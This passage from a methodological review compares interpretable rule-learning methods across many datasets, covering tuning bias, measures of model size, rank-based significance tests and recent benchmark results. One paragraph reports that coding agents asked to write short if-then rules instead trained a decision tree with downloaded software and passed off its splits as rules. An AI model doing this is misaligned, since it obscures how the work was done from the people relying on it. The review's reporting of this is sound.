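| CLIPPER, samples and hints | 23.2% | 21.7% | 12 |
| SLIPPER, all rows | 23.9% | 22.0% | 8 |

With the same samples, CLIPPER, which uses a language model, had a lower average error than SLIPPER, which uses greedy search, at all nine training sizes, including 100 rows. But the comparison didn't control for model size. At 1,200 rows, CLIPPER's median set had 8 rules and SLIPPER's had 5.5, so some of the 0.9-point difference in error may come from the additional rules.

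Greedy search has the advantage of easily using every row. With 2,000 rows, SLIPPER on the full data had an error of 21.3%, compared with 22.4% for CLIPPER with samples alone and 21.5% for its best version, which combines hints with further queries. Raising the sample in the prompt from 100 to 400 rows slightly increased the error on ten datasets used for development. Kumar and colleagues' tests suggest that this language model gets worse at estimating statistics as the sample grows. Hints help because SLIPPER's search does the counting.

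The median rule set had between 4.5 and 13.5 rules, depending on the version of CLIPPER and the training size. Single runs varied much more, from 1 to 74 rules for the version with hints and queries at 2,000 rows. Kumar and colleagues warn that the counts don't measure human effort, since one Python function can contain several conditions.

The loop mattered more than the choice of language model. With 250 rows, six models from different families had errors within 1.5 percentage points of each other. With 1,200 rows, Flash-Lite's error was 22.4% with the loop and 24.8% when it had to write a complete classifier in one reply. Replacing boosting with separate-and-conquer raised the error only to 22.5%, so the benefit seems to come from building the set one rule at a time.

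Kumar and colleagues also gave the whole task to coding agents, which can run programs. They asked OpenAI's Codex, running a model called Sol, for a classifier made of short if-then rules. In 10 of 24 runs, the agent downloaded standard machine-learning software, and in one case it trained a decision tree and copied the splits into its answer. After Kumar and colleagues banned this, the average error rose from 20.7% to 22.9%. The submitted rules looked the same as handwritten ones, so readers can't tell from the rules how they were found.

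### Background knowledge and familiar datasets

A language model can infer from the name "education" that a feature is related to income, while a greedy learner ignores names. To measure how much the names help, Kumar and colleagues replaced those of datasets, features, classes and categories with codes such as "a01" and left the numbers unchanged. With 250 training rows, CLIPPER's average error on eight datasets rose from 22.7% to 23.8%.

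This increase of 1.1 points is larger than CLIPPER's lead over SLIPPER. On the same eight datasets, SLIPPER's error was 23.0% with samples of 100 rows and 23.1% with all 250, so the language model was worse than greedy search at finding rules when it didn't have meaningful names. Removing the names raised error by 3.3 points for predicting whether water is drinkable and by 2.2 points on the Adult data, but lowered it by 2.2 points for predicting which students go to college. Names can increase error when they suggest a plausible association that doesn't hold in a particular table.

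Names can give a language model access to two kinds of knowledge. One is general knowledge, such as that people with more education tend to earn more. This would also help on a new table from a hospital or bank, and with few training rows it works like a good prior. The other is memory of the dataset itself. Adult and COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending, have been public for years, and the model was probably trained on some of the many papers and tutorials that discuss which of their features and cut points predict well. The renaming experiment removes most cues to both kinds of knowledge at once, so it can't separate their effects. It may also fail to rule out memory entirely, because distinctive numbers could still identify a dataset.

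This kind of memory undermines the usual test on held-out rows. Kumar and colleagues kept the test rows out of the prompts, but the published analyses that the model learned from may have used those same rows. The finished rules can't look up individual answers, and a few short rules can't store many of them. But if the test data influenced the model's choice of conditions, the test error isn't an independent measure and may be too low. SLIPPER has no such memory, so the comparison could favour CLIPPER for a reason that wouldn't apply to a new table.

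Kumar and colleagues ran one test on data labelled after the language model's training ended, but it used text instead of a table. The task was to recognise abstracts of economics papers that use machine learning. With 750 training abstracts, CLIPPER's error was 6.9% and SLIPPER's was 8.4%. However, CLIPPER was given the full text, while SLIPPER was given only a list of which words occurred. When CLIPPER was limited to the same word lists, its error was 9.0%, slightly higher than SLIPPER's. With only 50 training abstracts, CLIPPER still had the lower error, 13.6% against 17.7%, which fits the idea that general knowledge helps most when data are scarce. A similar test on tables that were never public would show how much of CLIPPER's lead on tabular data remains when the language model cannot have memorised the data.

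## How to compare rule learners fairly across many datasets

RIPPER classified about 81% of the Adult census data correctly in some of the experiments above and 85% in others. That gap is larger than many of the reported differences between learners, and most of it must come from the experimenters' choices, so those choices can decide which learner looks best.

### Datasets and binarisation

A researcher who picks a few datasets by hand can unintentionally favour one learner. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) started with all 450 datasets in the Penn Machine Learning Benchmark, a public collection, and applied fixed exclusion rules. They removed outdated and synthetic datasets, kept only two-class problems for classification, and discarded datasets that would have lost more than half their columns or rows because of missing values. This left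 79 datasets for classification and 137 for regression.

The choice of which datasets to exclude also affects the ranking. Synthetic data often follow an exact formula, which favours learners whose models have the same form. For example, the artificial monk-2 dataset accounted for more than half of the average lead that Pammer and colleagues' integer programme had over RIPPER. Keeping only two-class problems excludes datasets such as the 18-class chess endgames, where model sizes differed greatly. Billa and colleagues also warn that comparisons in the paper that introduces a method can unintentionally favour that method.

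The next choice is how to binarise the columns. Qiao and colleagues added a negated copy of every yes-or-no column for all learners except DR-Net, which can negate a column itself. The copies let the other learners express conditions such as "not married", but they can also change how a learner behaves. For example, doubling the number of columns means CLASSY needs one more bit to encode each condition, so it stops earlier.

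Researchers can give all learners the same binarised table to compare only their search methods, or let each learner process the original columns to compare the complete tools. This choice can change which learner is most accurate. On Huynh and colleagues' body-posture data, RIPPER was more accurate than LORD when RIPPER used its own cut points, but less accurate when it used LORD's. Either way, the cut points should come from the training rows alone.

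### Tuning, time limits and failed runs

Soegeng and colleagues tried 45 combinations of settings for TT-Sparse, 54 for RL-Net, 30 for CLASSY, 20 for RuleFit and only three for GLRM, which fits a weighted sum of rules found by column generation. Trying more combinations makes a learner more likely to have one that suits the data, but also more likely to get a high score by luck.

The range of settings tried for each learner matters as much as their number. GOSDT, which searches for an optimal small decision tree, was tuned over nine combinations of settings, all of which limited the depth to seven or less and penalized every leaf. On the diabetes data its trees had an average size of 5, compared with 14 for TT-Sparse. These limits on size may explain part of GOSDT's lower score.

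Treating all learners alike can also put some at a disadvantage. In *Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention*, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) reserve a quarter of each training fold for calibrating confidence and train every learner on the rest. With fivefold cross-validation, each learner trains on 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% of the rows. All learners get the same amount of data, but those that need many rows, or that need no calibration, may perform worse than they would in practice.

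Time limits mostly affect exact learners on large tables. The integer programme, for example, needed more than 15 minutes to beat a constant prediction on the Adult data. The same time limit can also allow different amounts of computation, as when Soegeng and colleagues ran the neural learners on graphics processors and the others on ordinary processors.

Some runs produce no model. In the same experiments, GOSDT ran out of memory on a forest-cover table with 423,680 rows, and RuleFit did so on a road-safety table with 111,762 rows. Leaving such datasets out of a learner's average favors learners that fail on difficult tables. Yu and colleagues counted unsolved cases as 0% accuracy, which is harsh, because a user whose learner fails can still predict the most common class. If that class makes up 70% of the rows, scoring one failure as 0% instead of 70% lowers an average over ten datasets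 by seven percentage points. The accuracy of this default prediction is usually the most realistic score for a failed run, provided the researchers adopt this rule before they see the results.

### Accuracy or AUC

Accuracy measures decisions, while AUC measures how well a model orders cases by risk. If a model outputs only classes, all the rows in a predicted class are tied, and its AUC is

(share of positive rows classified correctly + share of negative rows classified correctly) / 2

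Suppose a rule set classifies 80% of the positive rows and 90% of the negative rows correctly. For a random pair of one positive and one negative row, it ranks the positive row higher with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and ties the two with probability 0.26. A tie counts as half, so the AUC is 0.72 + 0.13 = 0.85.

A learner that attaches a probability to each rule can break many of these ties without changing any decisions. CLASSY got a much higher AUC than RIPPER on the Adult data this way, with the same accuracy. A comparison based on AUC should therefore let every learner output probabilities, such as the share of positives among the training rows each rule covers. Someone who wants a tool for yes-or-no decisions should look at accuracy, or at errors weighted by severity if some are worse than others.

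### Why leaves, rules and weighted terms are different units

Soegeng and colleagues print two models for a dataset on whether past blood donors give blood again. One is a GOSDT tree, which amounts to a chain of four tests:

if a, then no; else if b, then no; else if c, then yes; else if d, then no; else yes

The other is a CLASSY list:

if p and q and r, then yes; else if r, then no; else no

p stands for "has given at least 1,500 units of blood" (the dataset's own measure), q for "first gave less than 59 months ago", and r for "last gave less than 7 months ago". The published complexity is 14 for the tree and 8 for the list, but other ways of counting give different results.

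| Way of counting | Tree | List |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves, or rules including the default | 5 | 3 |
| Conditions as written | 4 | 4 |
| Published complexity | 14 | 8 |
| Stand-alone rules for "yes", simplified | 6 | 3 |
| Stand-alone rules for "no", simplified | 4 | 3 |

The tree's total of 14 is the sum of the path lengths to its five leaves, 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 4, so the first test is counted five times. The list's total is 8 if the second rule also includes the first rule's three conditions and the default adds one. The two models are equally long when each is written as a chain of tests.

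Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez measure a tree's size by its number of leaves, treating each leaf as a rule. This count doesn't capture rule length, since the path lengths in a 16-leaf tree can add up to anything from 64, if the tree is balanced, to 135, if it is a chain. Their trees are also fuzzy, so a row near a cut point partly satisfies both branches. Several leaves may then contribute to one prediction, and a reader has to follow all of them.

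Even a single condition can be hard to define. In the printed examples, the interval "word number above 1 and at most 8" counts as one condition in a GLRM model, while an interval in a RuleFit model counts as two. The same RuleFit model has a published complexity of 15, and nine of those units are numeric features multiplied by weights. A reader can check "age over 50" at a glance but has to do arithmetic to evaluate "12.63 times feature 5".

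The amount of information in a rule also varies between methods. Shiraishi, Ishibuchi and Nakata (2026), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Classifier Systems as Universal Approximators*, compare two systems that evolve rules for predicting numbers. With n inputs, each rule in the older system, XCSF, contains a formula with n + 1 weights, while each rule in their own system, KACS, has two. On one ten-input problem, XCSF used 3.1 times as many rules as KACS but 17 times as many weights. They don't claim that KACS is easier to understand overall, since a reader has to combine the outputs of its many small rule sets.

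### A common conversion

Trees, lists and sets become more comparable if researchers convert them all into the same form:

1. Split every condition into single tests, so that an interval counts as two.
2. Write the model as stand-alone rules. For a tree, use the path to each leaf. For a list, add to each rule the requirement that all earlier rules fail. The rules of a one-class set already stand alone.
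3. Keep the rules for one class, the same for every model, and let the other class be the default.
4. Remove redundant conditions and rules with the same simplification program for every model.
5. Report the number of rules and the total conditions.

For the blood-donation tree, the paths for "yes" are (not a, not b, c) and (not a, not b, not c, not d). The test "not c" in the second path is redundant because the first path already covers rows with c. Removing it leaves two rules with six conditions in total, while the list becomes one rule with three conditions. If the rules for "no" are counted instead, the tree has four conditions and the list has three, so researchers should report the sizes for both classes when the choice matters.

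This conversion keeps the predicted classes but discards the probabilities. The CLASSY list gives "no" a probability of 71% under its second rule and 89% under the default, so a comparison based on AUC must keep these two cases separate. With the cases separate, the second rule becomes (r and not p) or (r and not q), and the list has seven conditions. The tree has ten if one of its two longest paths is used as the default.

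Long lists can grow exponentially in the second step, as the AND of ten two-way ORs does when written as a DNF. For such models, the average number of conditions a person must read per case is a better common measure because it needs no expansion. Weighted models have the same problem, since a short points score can require hundreds of stand-alone rules. Reporting the weighted terms separately is clearer than treating them as rules. Billa and colleagues avoid the problem by evaluating different kinds of models mainly on predictive performance and not comparing their interpretability.

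### One model, a front or a size budget

The simplest design is to tune each learner for accuracy and report one model per dataset. This shows what a user who cares mostly about accuracy would get, but the models may differ greatly in size. On the Adult data, for example, DR-Net was more accurate than Bayesian rule sets, but its models were five times as large. That comparison doesn't show which learner produces more accurate small models.

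A second design varies each learner's settings and plots its Pareto front, so readers can choose the trade-off they prefer. Fronts often cross, and any single number that summarises them depends on the scale of the size axis. Suppose one learner leads from 5 to 10 conditions and another from 10 to 100. The second leads on 95% of a linear axis but only 77% of a logarithmic one.

The third design sets a size limit, such as 20 conditions, and compares the accuracy of the best model each learner can produce within it. Researchers can repeat the test at 10, 50 and 100 conditions. This design is suited to measuring how much a size limit reduces accuracy, but it favours learners with fine control over size. A learner whose models jump from 8 conditions to 25, for example, can use only 8 of the 20 allowed.

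### Picking the best point by test score

Fronts are prone to a bias that a plot doesn't reveal. Suppose two learners are equally good, and every setting of each has a true accuracy of 80%. On 200 test rows, measured accuracy varies around 80% with a standard deviation of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 2.8 percentage points

If a researcher reports each learner's best test score, the expected result is above 80%. For independent scores, the expected maximum is 0.85 standard deviations above the mean with three settings and 2.2 with 45, so the learner with three settings would appear to reach 82.4% and the one with 45 would appear to reach 86.2%. In practice, the scores are correlated because the settings are tested on the same rows and often misclassify the same ones. With a correlation of 0.75, the bias is half as large, but the learner with 45 settings still appears almost two points better.

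Nested cross-validation prevents this by using separate rows for choosing settings and for measuring accuracy:

1. Divide the table into five outer folds and set one aside.
2. Divide the other four into inner folds, and use these to score every setting.
3. Retrain with the best setting on all four outer folds.
4. Measure accuracy and size, using the fold set aside for accuracy.
5. Repeat with each outer fold in turn and average the results.

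A lucky score in step 2 can still lead to a poor choice of setting, but it no longer raises the reported accuracy. With five inner folds, the procedure takes 1,130 training runs for 45 settings and 80 runs for three. It also works for a front if step 2 selects the best setting within each size budget. The retrained model may slightly exceed its budget, so researchers need to decide how to handle that case, for example by moving to the next best setting.

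Qiao and colleagues used nested fivefold cross-validation to choose each rule learner's settings for their main table. For their fronts of accuracy against model size, they instead picked sets of values by hand and joined the points that were best on the resulting fivefold averages. Because these points were selected partly on their test scores, the main table is better evidence for DR-Net's accuracy. However, the paper compares learners at similar sizes only in the fronts.

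Soegeng and colleagues describe choosing settings on validation rows and then scoring the model on a separate test set. But they write that their main tables show "the best Pareto-optimal configuration per model", so it is unclear whether test scores influenced the selection. If they did, the comparison is biased towards TT-Sparse over learners with fewer settings.

### Average ranks and the critical difference

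Averaging accuracy over many datasets lets a few with large differences dominate. Ranks avoid this. On each dataset, the best learner gets rank 1, the next rank 2, and so on, and tied learners share the mean of their places. For k learners and N datasets, the average rank of learner j is

Rⱼ = (1/N) × Σ rᵢⱼ

where rᵢⱼ is its rank on dataset i. The Friedman test checks whether the average ranks differ more than chance would explain if all the learners were equally good:

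Q = 12N / [k(k + 1)] × [Σ Rⱼ² − k(k + 1)²/4]

If Q is large, the Nemenyi test compares pairs of learners. Two average ranks differ significantly if the gap between them is at least the critical difference,

CD = q × √[k(k + 1) / 6N]

where q depends on the number of learners and the significance level. For nine learners and the 5% level, q is 3.10.

Soegeng and colleagues name the Friedman test and report average ranks for nine interpretable learners on the two-class datasets, but they don't give a test statistic. Their table lists 14 datasets, but the average ranks fit 15. Each learner's ranks must add up to a whole or half number, even with ties. GLRM's average of 3.6 would require a sum of about 50.4 over 14 datasets, whereas over 15 the sum is 54. All nine reported averages are multiples of 1/15, after rounding.

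With N = 15, Q is 86.1, far above the 5% threshold of 15.5, so the learners differ as a group. The critical difference is 3.10 × √(90/90) = 3.10.

| Learner | Average rank | Gap to TT-Sparse | Separated by the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| TT-Sparse | 1.53 | – | – |
| RuleFit | 3.07 | 1.53 | no |
| GLRM | 3.60 | 2.07 | no |
| CLASSY | 3.80 | 2.27 | no |
| NeuRules | 4.80 | 3.27 | yes |
| RRL | 4.87 | 3.33 | yes |
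| DWN (a network of lookup tables) | 7.13 | 5.60 | yes |
| RL-Net | 7.93 | 6.40 | yes |
| GOSDT | 8.27 | 6.73 | yes |

The test separates TT-Sparse from five learners but not from RuleFit, GLRM or CLASSY. With 14 datasets the critical difference would be 3.21, and the conclusions would be the same. If the average ranks stayed the same, separating TT-Sparse from RuleFit would take 62 datasets.

Failed runs also affect average ranks. If RuleFit was ranked ninth on the dataset where it ran out of memory, excluding that dataset would change its average rank from 3.07 to 2.64 over the remaining 14.

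A gap below the critical difference doesn't show that two learners are equally good. TT-Sparse had a higher AUC than GLRM on at least 11 of the 14 datasets in the table, so a test of this pair alone might well find a significant difference.

### Objections to tests based on average ranks

Benavoli, Corani and Mangili objected in 2016 that the Nemenyi test's verdict on two learners depends on which others are in the comparison. Suppose nine learners compete on 15 datasets. On eight of them, learner A finishes one place ahead of learner B. On the other seven, B comes first and A last. A's average rank is then worse by

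(7 × 8 − 8 × 1) / 15 = 3.2

This exceeds the critical difference of 3.10, so B is significantly better under the test. Without the other seven learners, A leads by eight wins to seven and the difference is not significant, even though the results of A and B are unchanged. Researchers who want their new method to look good could change the test's outcome by adding weak competitors.

Benavoli and colleagues recommend testing each pair of learners separately, for example with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. This test takes the difference between the two learners' scores on each dataset, ranks the differences by absolute size, and adds up the ranks of the differences that favour each learner. If the learners are equally good, each difference is as likely to favour one as the other, so all 2^N patterns of signs across N datasets are equally probable.

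Shiraishi and colleagues applied the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to average errors on eight problems. KACS had the lower test error on seven. XCSF had the lower error on the other, where the difference was the third smallest, so the rank sum in XCSF's favour is 3. Five of the 256 possible sign patterns give a sum of 3 or less: those where XCSF gets no ranks, rank 1, rank 2, rank 3, or ranks 1 and 2 together. Counting both directions, the p-value is 10/256 = 0.039, which matches the published figure.

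Running many tests makes false positives more likely, and Holm's correction adjusts for this. It sorts the m p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Shiraishi and colleagues report tests of five measures across the problems. KACS had fewer rules, fewer weights and a better combined score for error and size, each with p = 0.0078, which is below the first three thresholds of 0.010, 0.0125 and 0.0167. The p-value for test error is 0.039, which is above the next threshold of 0.025. After correction, the evidence for smaller models is stronger than the evidence for lower error.

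With eight datasets, 2/256 = 0.0078 is also the lowest p-value the test can give. A learner that beat seven competitors on every dataset would still have no significant result after correction, because the first threshold would be 0.05/7 = 0.0071. Studies that compare many learners need more than eight datasets.

### Why repeated runs are weaker evidence

Researchers can get thirty scores from one dataset by repeating cross-validation, but those scores are not independent. In tenfold cross-validation, any two training sets share eight of their nine folds, so a pattern peculiar to the dataset helps or harms a learner in nearly every run. Repeating the experiment also can't show how the learner would perform on data from another source, such as a different hospital, or on another kind of problem.

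If a test treats the runs as independent, adding more of them eventually makes almost any small difference significant. Nadeau and Bengio proposed a common correction in 2003. For J random splits, it replaces the usual variance of the mean difference, s²/J, with

s² × (1/J + test rows / training rows)

With 30 splits into 90% training and 10% test rows, the corrected standard error is 2.1 times as large as the usual one. Extra splits can't reduce it to zero because the correction adds a term that doesn't depend on the number of splits.

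Murali Krishnan and Hougen (2026) compare SR4-Fit, their variant of RuleFit, with the original over 30 trials. Their main data describe US House elections, with 2006 to 2013 for training and 2014 to 2016 for testing. Without past vote shares as features, SR4-Fit was more accurate in all 30 trials on three of four feature sets, with p-values below 0.0001. This is strong evidence that the lead doesn't depend on random choices in training, but much weaker evidence about other elections, because every trial uses the same years and the four feature sets describe the same districts.

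Murali Krishnan and Hougen also used one-sided tests, which can detect only an advantage for SR4-Fit. In one comparison, on predicting the Democratic vote share, they reported a p-value of 1.0000, but a test in the other direction would have given about 0.00004 in favour of RuleFit. Researchers should use two-sided tests when either learner could be better.

A test of claims about learners in general should use one average score from each dataset. Shiraishi and colleagues test the 30 runs within each problem, then separately test the eight averages across problems.

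### A Bayesian alternative

Even a valid p-value doesn't give the probability that one learner is better, and it can't show that two learners are practically equal. In 2017 Benavoli, Corani, Demšar and Zaffalon proposed Bayesian tests that address both problems. The researcher first decides which differences are too small to matter, for example those within one percentage point of accuracy. The tests then give the probabilities that the first learner is practically better, that the second is, and that the two are practically equivalent.

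The simplest version counts datasets in each category. If differences in error below 0.01 don't matter for target values that range from −1 to 1, KACS is better than XCSF on five problems, equivalent on two and worse on one. A cautious prior adds one imaginary problem to the equivalent category. The unknown shares of the three outcomes among all similar problems then follow a Dirichlet distribution with parameters 5, 3 and 1. "KACS is better" has a 76% probability of being the most common outcome, compared with 22% for "equivalent" and 2% for "XCSF is better".

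This shows the uncertainty more clearly than p = 0.039, but the result depends on the chosen limit of 0.01 and on the prior. The version corresponding to the Wilcoxon test also accounts for the sizes of the differences, and a more elaborate version models the correlation between folds. All of them still rely on the datasets being a fair sample of the problems people care about.

### Composite interpretability scores

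Some researchers combine several measures into one number, which makes ranking easy. Murali Krishnan and Hougen define a Rule Understandability Score with three equally weighted parts:

(1/3) × [stability + (1 − scaled rule count) + (1 − scaled mean rule length)]

Stability measures how similar the rule sets from different training runs are. For two rule sets, it is twice the number of rules they share, divided by the sum of their rule counts. Scaling sets the lowest value in the comparison to 0 and the highest to 1. A second score adds predictive performance as a fourth part and weights each part at 25%.

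On the election classification data, a random forest has an average score of 0.49 and a single decision tree has 0.25, though it seems unlikely that a forest of trees is easier to understand than one tree. The results for the smallest feature set, with past vote shares included, show how the forest can score higher.

| Model | Rules | Mean rule length | Total conditions (approx.) | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
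| Decision tree | 10.0 | 4.4 | 44 | 0.05 |
| SR4-Fit | 19.3 | 3.0 | 58 | 0.48 |
| RuleFit | 19.3 | 3.0 | 58 | 0.48 |
| Random forest | 86.4 | 1.9 | 164 | 0.05 |

The tree gets full marks for rule count and none for rule length, and the forest gets the reverse. Both have almost no stability, so both score about a third, although the forest has nearly four times as many conditions. SR4-Fit scores much higher, largely because of its stability, which is useful but doesn't make a given rule set easier to read.

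Another problem with the scaling is that a model's score depends on the other models in the comparison. When predicting the Democratic vote share from a larger feature set, the forest had 8,162 rules, RuleFit 35, SR4-Fit 34 and the tree 12. RuleFit therefore scores 0.997 out of 1 for its rule count, but without the forest it would have the most rules and score 0. The scaling also changes how much a single rule affects the score, even though the nominal weights are the same. One hundredth of the scale equals 82 rules here but less than one rule in the table above.

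Stability can be misleading too. In that regression task, RuleFit's models always had 35 terms, and the stability was always 0.771, which means any two runs shared 27 terms. If those are mostly numeric features, the rules may have changed completely from run to run.

Equal weights have no special justification, because nobody has measured how many extra rules a reader would accept for a given gain in stability or accuracy. If researchers report each component of the score separately, readers can apply their own weights and check whether a different learner ranks first.

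## What comparisons across many datasets have found

Four groups of researchers published broad comparisons of interpretable learners in 2026. None held all the learners to the same size limit, and the groups used different scores, so their results can't be merged into one ranking.

| Comparison | Datasets | Interpretable learners | Score | Measure of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soegeng and colleagues | 28 | 9 | AUC, or R² for numeric targets | conditions and weighted terms |
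| Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez | 30 | 13 | accuracy | rules or leaves |
| Kumar and colleagues | 8 | 12 | error | separate limits for each learner |
| Billa and colleagues | 216 | 16 | F1, or R² for numeric targets | nodes for trees, non-zero terms for linear models |

Only Billa and colleagues had no method of their own in the comparison.

### TT-Sparse against a neural network

Soegeng and colleagues compared TT-Sparse, which adds up weighted formulas and single features, with eight other interpretable learners and TabM, a 2025 neural network for tables that is not designed to be readable. Fourteen of the datasets have two classes, seven have more, and seven have a numeric target. The researchers held out 20% of each table for testing and chose settings by their score on validation rows, without limiting model size. Test scores may also have influenced which settings they reported, and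 they have a commercial interest in TT-Sparse.

The table gives AUC and size for seven of the two-class datasets. GLRM usually produced smaller models than TT-Sparse on the larger tables.

| Dataset | Rows | TT-Sparse | GLRM | TabM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 918 | 0.931, 11 | 0.915, 39 | 0.924 |
| Diabetes | 768 | 0.821, 14 | 0.780, 87 | 0.796 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 4,966 | 0.730, 9 | 0.724, 38 | 0.731 |
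| Bank marketing | 45,210 | 0.910, 112 | 0.893, 38 | 0.935 |
| Adult | 48,842 | 0.915, 152 | 0.896, 28 | 0.923 |
| Electricity | 38,474 | 0.882, 99 | 0.871, 61 | 0.967 |
| Road safety | 111,762 | 0.776, 236 | 0.760, 24 | 0.885 |

On heart disease, TT-Sparse matched the neural network with 11 conditions. Its lead of 0.007 is too small to mean much on a dataset of this size. The published spread in the number of conditions is 15, so some of the five runs must have produced much larger models than others.

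TT-Sparse had a higher AUC than TabM on five of the 14 two-class datasets, including all four with 1,000 rows or fewer. TabM's lead exceeded 0.08 on four datasets, all with more than 38,000 rows. The largest gap was on forest cover, where TT-Sparse reached 0.855 with 194 conditions and TabM reached 0.980. On endgames from the board game Jungle, TT-Sparse reached 0.892 with 262 conditions and TabM reached 0.997.

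Rules aren't always at a disadvantage on large datasets. Adult and bank marketing each have more than 45,000 rows, and the gap between rules and more flexible models is less than 0.03 on both. More rows help a flexible model only if there is an intricate pattern to learn. The position in an endgame determines the outcome exactly, but income in Adult is only partly predictable, because people with the same recorded education, age and job can have very different incomes.

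On the last four datasets in the table, TT-Sparse used 1.6 to 10 times as many conditions as GLRM, but its AUC was only 0.012 to 0.019 higher. On road safety, the rule-list learner CLASSY came closer to TabM with an AUC of 0.844, but its list had 1,348 conditions. Soegeng and colleagues treat 50 conditions as the most that people can understand, and TT-Sparse's models exceeded this limit on ten of the 14 two-class datasets.

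TT-Sparse had the highest AUC of the interpretable learners on all seven datasets with three or more classes. Some of these datasets were easy. TT-Sparse separated three penguin species perfectly with a model of size 6, but needed one of size 252 to rate cars.

On numeric targets, RuleFit had a slightly better average rank than TT-Sparse, and both were often far behind TabM. For bicycle rentals, for example, RuleFit explained 74% of the variance with a size of 127, TT-Sparse explained 70% with a size of 299, and TabM explained 95%. For crime rates, however, RuleFit matched TabM at 65% with a size of 79, while TT-Sparse explained 36%.

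### Six fuzzy rules and a tree forty times larger

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez presented FERL, which learns fuzzy rules. A condition such as "age below 50" is either true or false in an ordinary rule, but can hold to a degree in a fuzzy one. If the cut is at 50 and the transition runs from 45 to 55, a person aged 48 is "young" to degree 0.7 and "old" to degree 0.3. The strength of a rule is the product of the degrees of its conditions.

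FERL then pools the evidence from all the rules that partly apply. Suppose "young" predicts healthy with 90% probability and "old" predicts ill with 80%. For the 48-year-old, the pooled evidence gives 59% support to healthy and 16% to ill, and leaves 25% undecided, so FERL predicts healthy. When the undecided share is large enough, FERL can return several possible classes instead of one, but the accuracies below count only its single best guess.

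The 30 datasets have up to 19,020 rows and 11 classes. The researchers used fivefold cross-validation and tested three versions of FERL. The compact version allows at most 15 rules and uses fixed categories such as "low", "medium" and "high". The medium version allows 50 rules and learns its cut points from the data, and the deep version allows many more rules.

| Learner | Mean accuracy | Mean number of rules or leaves |
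|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 86.6% | – |
| FERL, deep | 83.2% | 143 |
| Logistic regression | 81.1% | – |
| FIGS (a sum of small trees) | 80.6% | 28 |
| CART | 79.8% | 175 |
| NeuRules | 79.3% | 19 |
| FERL, medium | 79.2% | 43 |
| C4.5 | 78.2% | 254 |
| FERL, compact | 77.8% | 6 |
| RL-Net | 74.8% | 195 |
| SamRuLe | 70.5% | 15 |

The compact version came within half a point of C4.5's accuracy, though C4.5's trees were more than 40 times as large. C4.5's trees were much larger than necessary, since CART was more accurate with fewer leaves and FIGS was more accurate still with 28. Size alone explains little of the variation in accuracy between learners. SamRuLe and NeuRules had similar rule counts, but their accuracies differed by almost nine points.

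FERL's deep version was significantly more accurate than every other rule or tree learner, but not significantly more accurate than logistic regression, which it beat on 17 datasets, lost to on 12 and tied with on one. Half of its average lead of 2.1 points over logistic regression comes from one dataset, *banana*, where the two classes form interlocking crescents in two features. A weighted sum of the features can't separate them, so logistic regression reached only 57%, compared with 90% for FERL. On *twonorm*, the best boundary is a sloping plane through 20 dimensions. Logistic regression reached 98% there, while FERL reached 86% because it had to approximate the slope with steps.

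However, logistic regression isn't necessarily compact, because it normally gives a weight to every feature. In a separate test, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez classified photographs of 20 bird species from attributes that a neural network had detected. Logistic regression was right on 88.5% of the photographs and FERL on 86.3%. When logistic regression could use only as many attributes as FERL, its accuracy fell to 74.2%. On photographs of 50 kinds of animal, its accuracy was 95.8% with or without this limit.

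### Twelve learners on small training sets

Kumar and colleagues ran their survey to choose a starting point for CLIPPER, their learner that uses a language model. They trained twelve existing learners on eight two-class datasets, with up to five training sizes and ten random samples of each size. One dataset was large enough for only three sizes, so this should give 4,560 runs. They report 4,510, and the missing 50 are the runs in which one of the two implementations of SLIPPER failed.

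The other implementation, which the researchers wrote themselves, was the best of the rule learners, followed by CORELS. One of the researchers, William Cohen, also co-invented SLIPPER. The learners mostly ran with default settings, which limit size in different ways. The table shows results for seven datasets with 1,200 training rows.

| Learner | Mean test error | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted stumps | 21.7% | 15 one-condition tests |
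| RuleFit | 21.8% | at most 30 rules, plus numeric features |
| SLIPPER | 22.0% | about 8 rules |
| FIGS | 22.0% | at most 12 splits |
| CORELS | 23.0% | each rule must correct about 12 errors |
| Greedy rule list | 24.2% | at most 5 rules |
| SkopeRules | 28.0% | – |

Boosted stumps and RuleFit had slightly lower errors than SLIPPER, but Kumar and colleagues classify those two methods as ensembles rather than rule learners. SLIPPER also adds up weighted rules, so it differs little from them in this respect.

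CORELS ranked second because of its results on the small training sets. With 250 rows, its average error on the same seven datasets was 24.2%, compared with 25.5% for FIGS. With 1,200 rows, FIGS improved by 3.5 points and CORELS by only 1.2, and FIGS overtook it. This fits the theory of overfitting, in which a tight limit on model size helps most when data are scarce. On the stroke data, for example, CORELS with 250 rows always predicted "no stroke" and was wrong 4.9% of the time, while FIGS was wrong 8.3% of the time.

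Differences between learners are bound to look small on some of these datasets because the features contain so little information about the class. On the stroke data, no learner in the published tables beat always predicting the larger class, even with 1,200 rows. The best improvement over that baseline was one percentage point on bank marketing and 1.6 points on whether water is drinkable. Averaged over the seven datasets, the baseline has an error of about 28%, and even the best learners removed less than a quarter of those errors.

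### Trees and additive models on 216 datasets

Billa and colleagues used far more datasets than the other studies and tested seven classifiers: logistic regression, naive Bayes, nearest neighbours, ordinary decision trees, GOSDT's optimal trees, and two kinds of additive model. None of these learns rule sets or rule lists, so the study's only evidence about rules comes from the trees.

An additive model computes a score of the form

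b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

Each f is a curve showing how one feature raises or lowers the score, and a reader can plot each curve separately. Explainable boosting machines (EBMs) learn these curves with boosted trees and may add terms for pairs of features. IGANN, the other additive model, learns its curves with neural networks.

The researchers tuned each method with up to 50 trials per setting and measured F1, which combines the share of predicted positives that are correct with the share of actual positives the model finds. EBMs did slightly better than the rest and naive Bayes did worse. The results of the other five overlapped too much to rank them. Sorting the datasets by properties such as row count or class balance produced no consistent ranking either.

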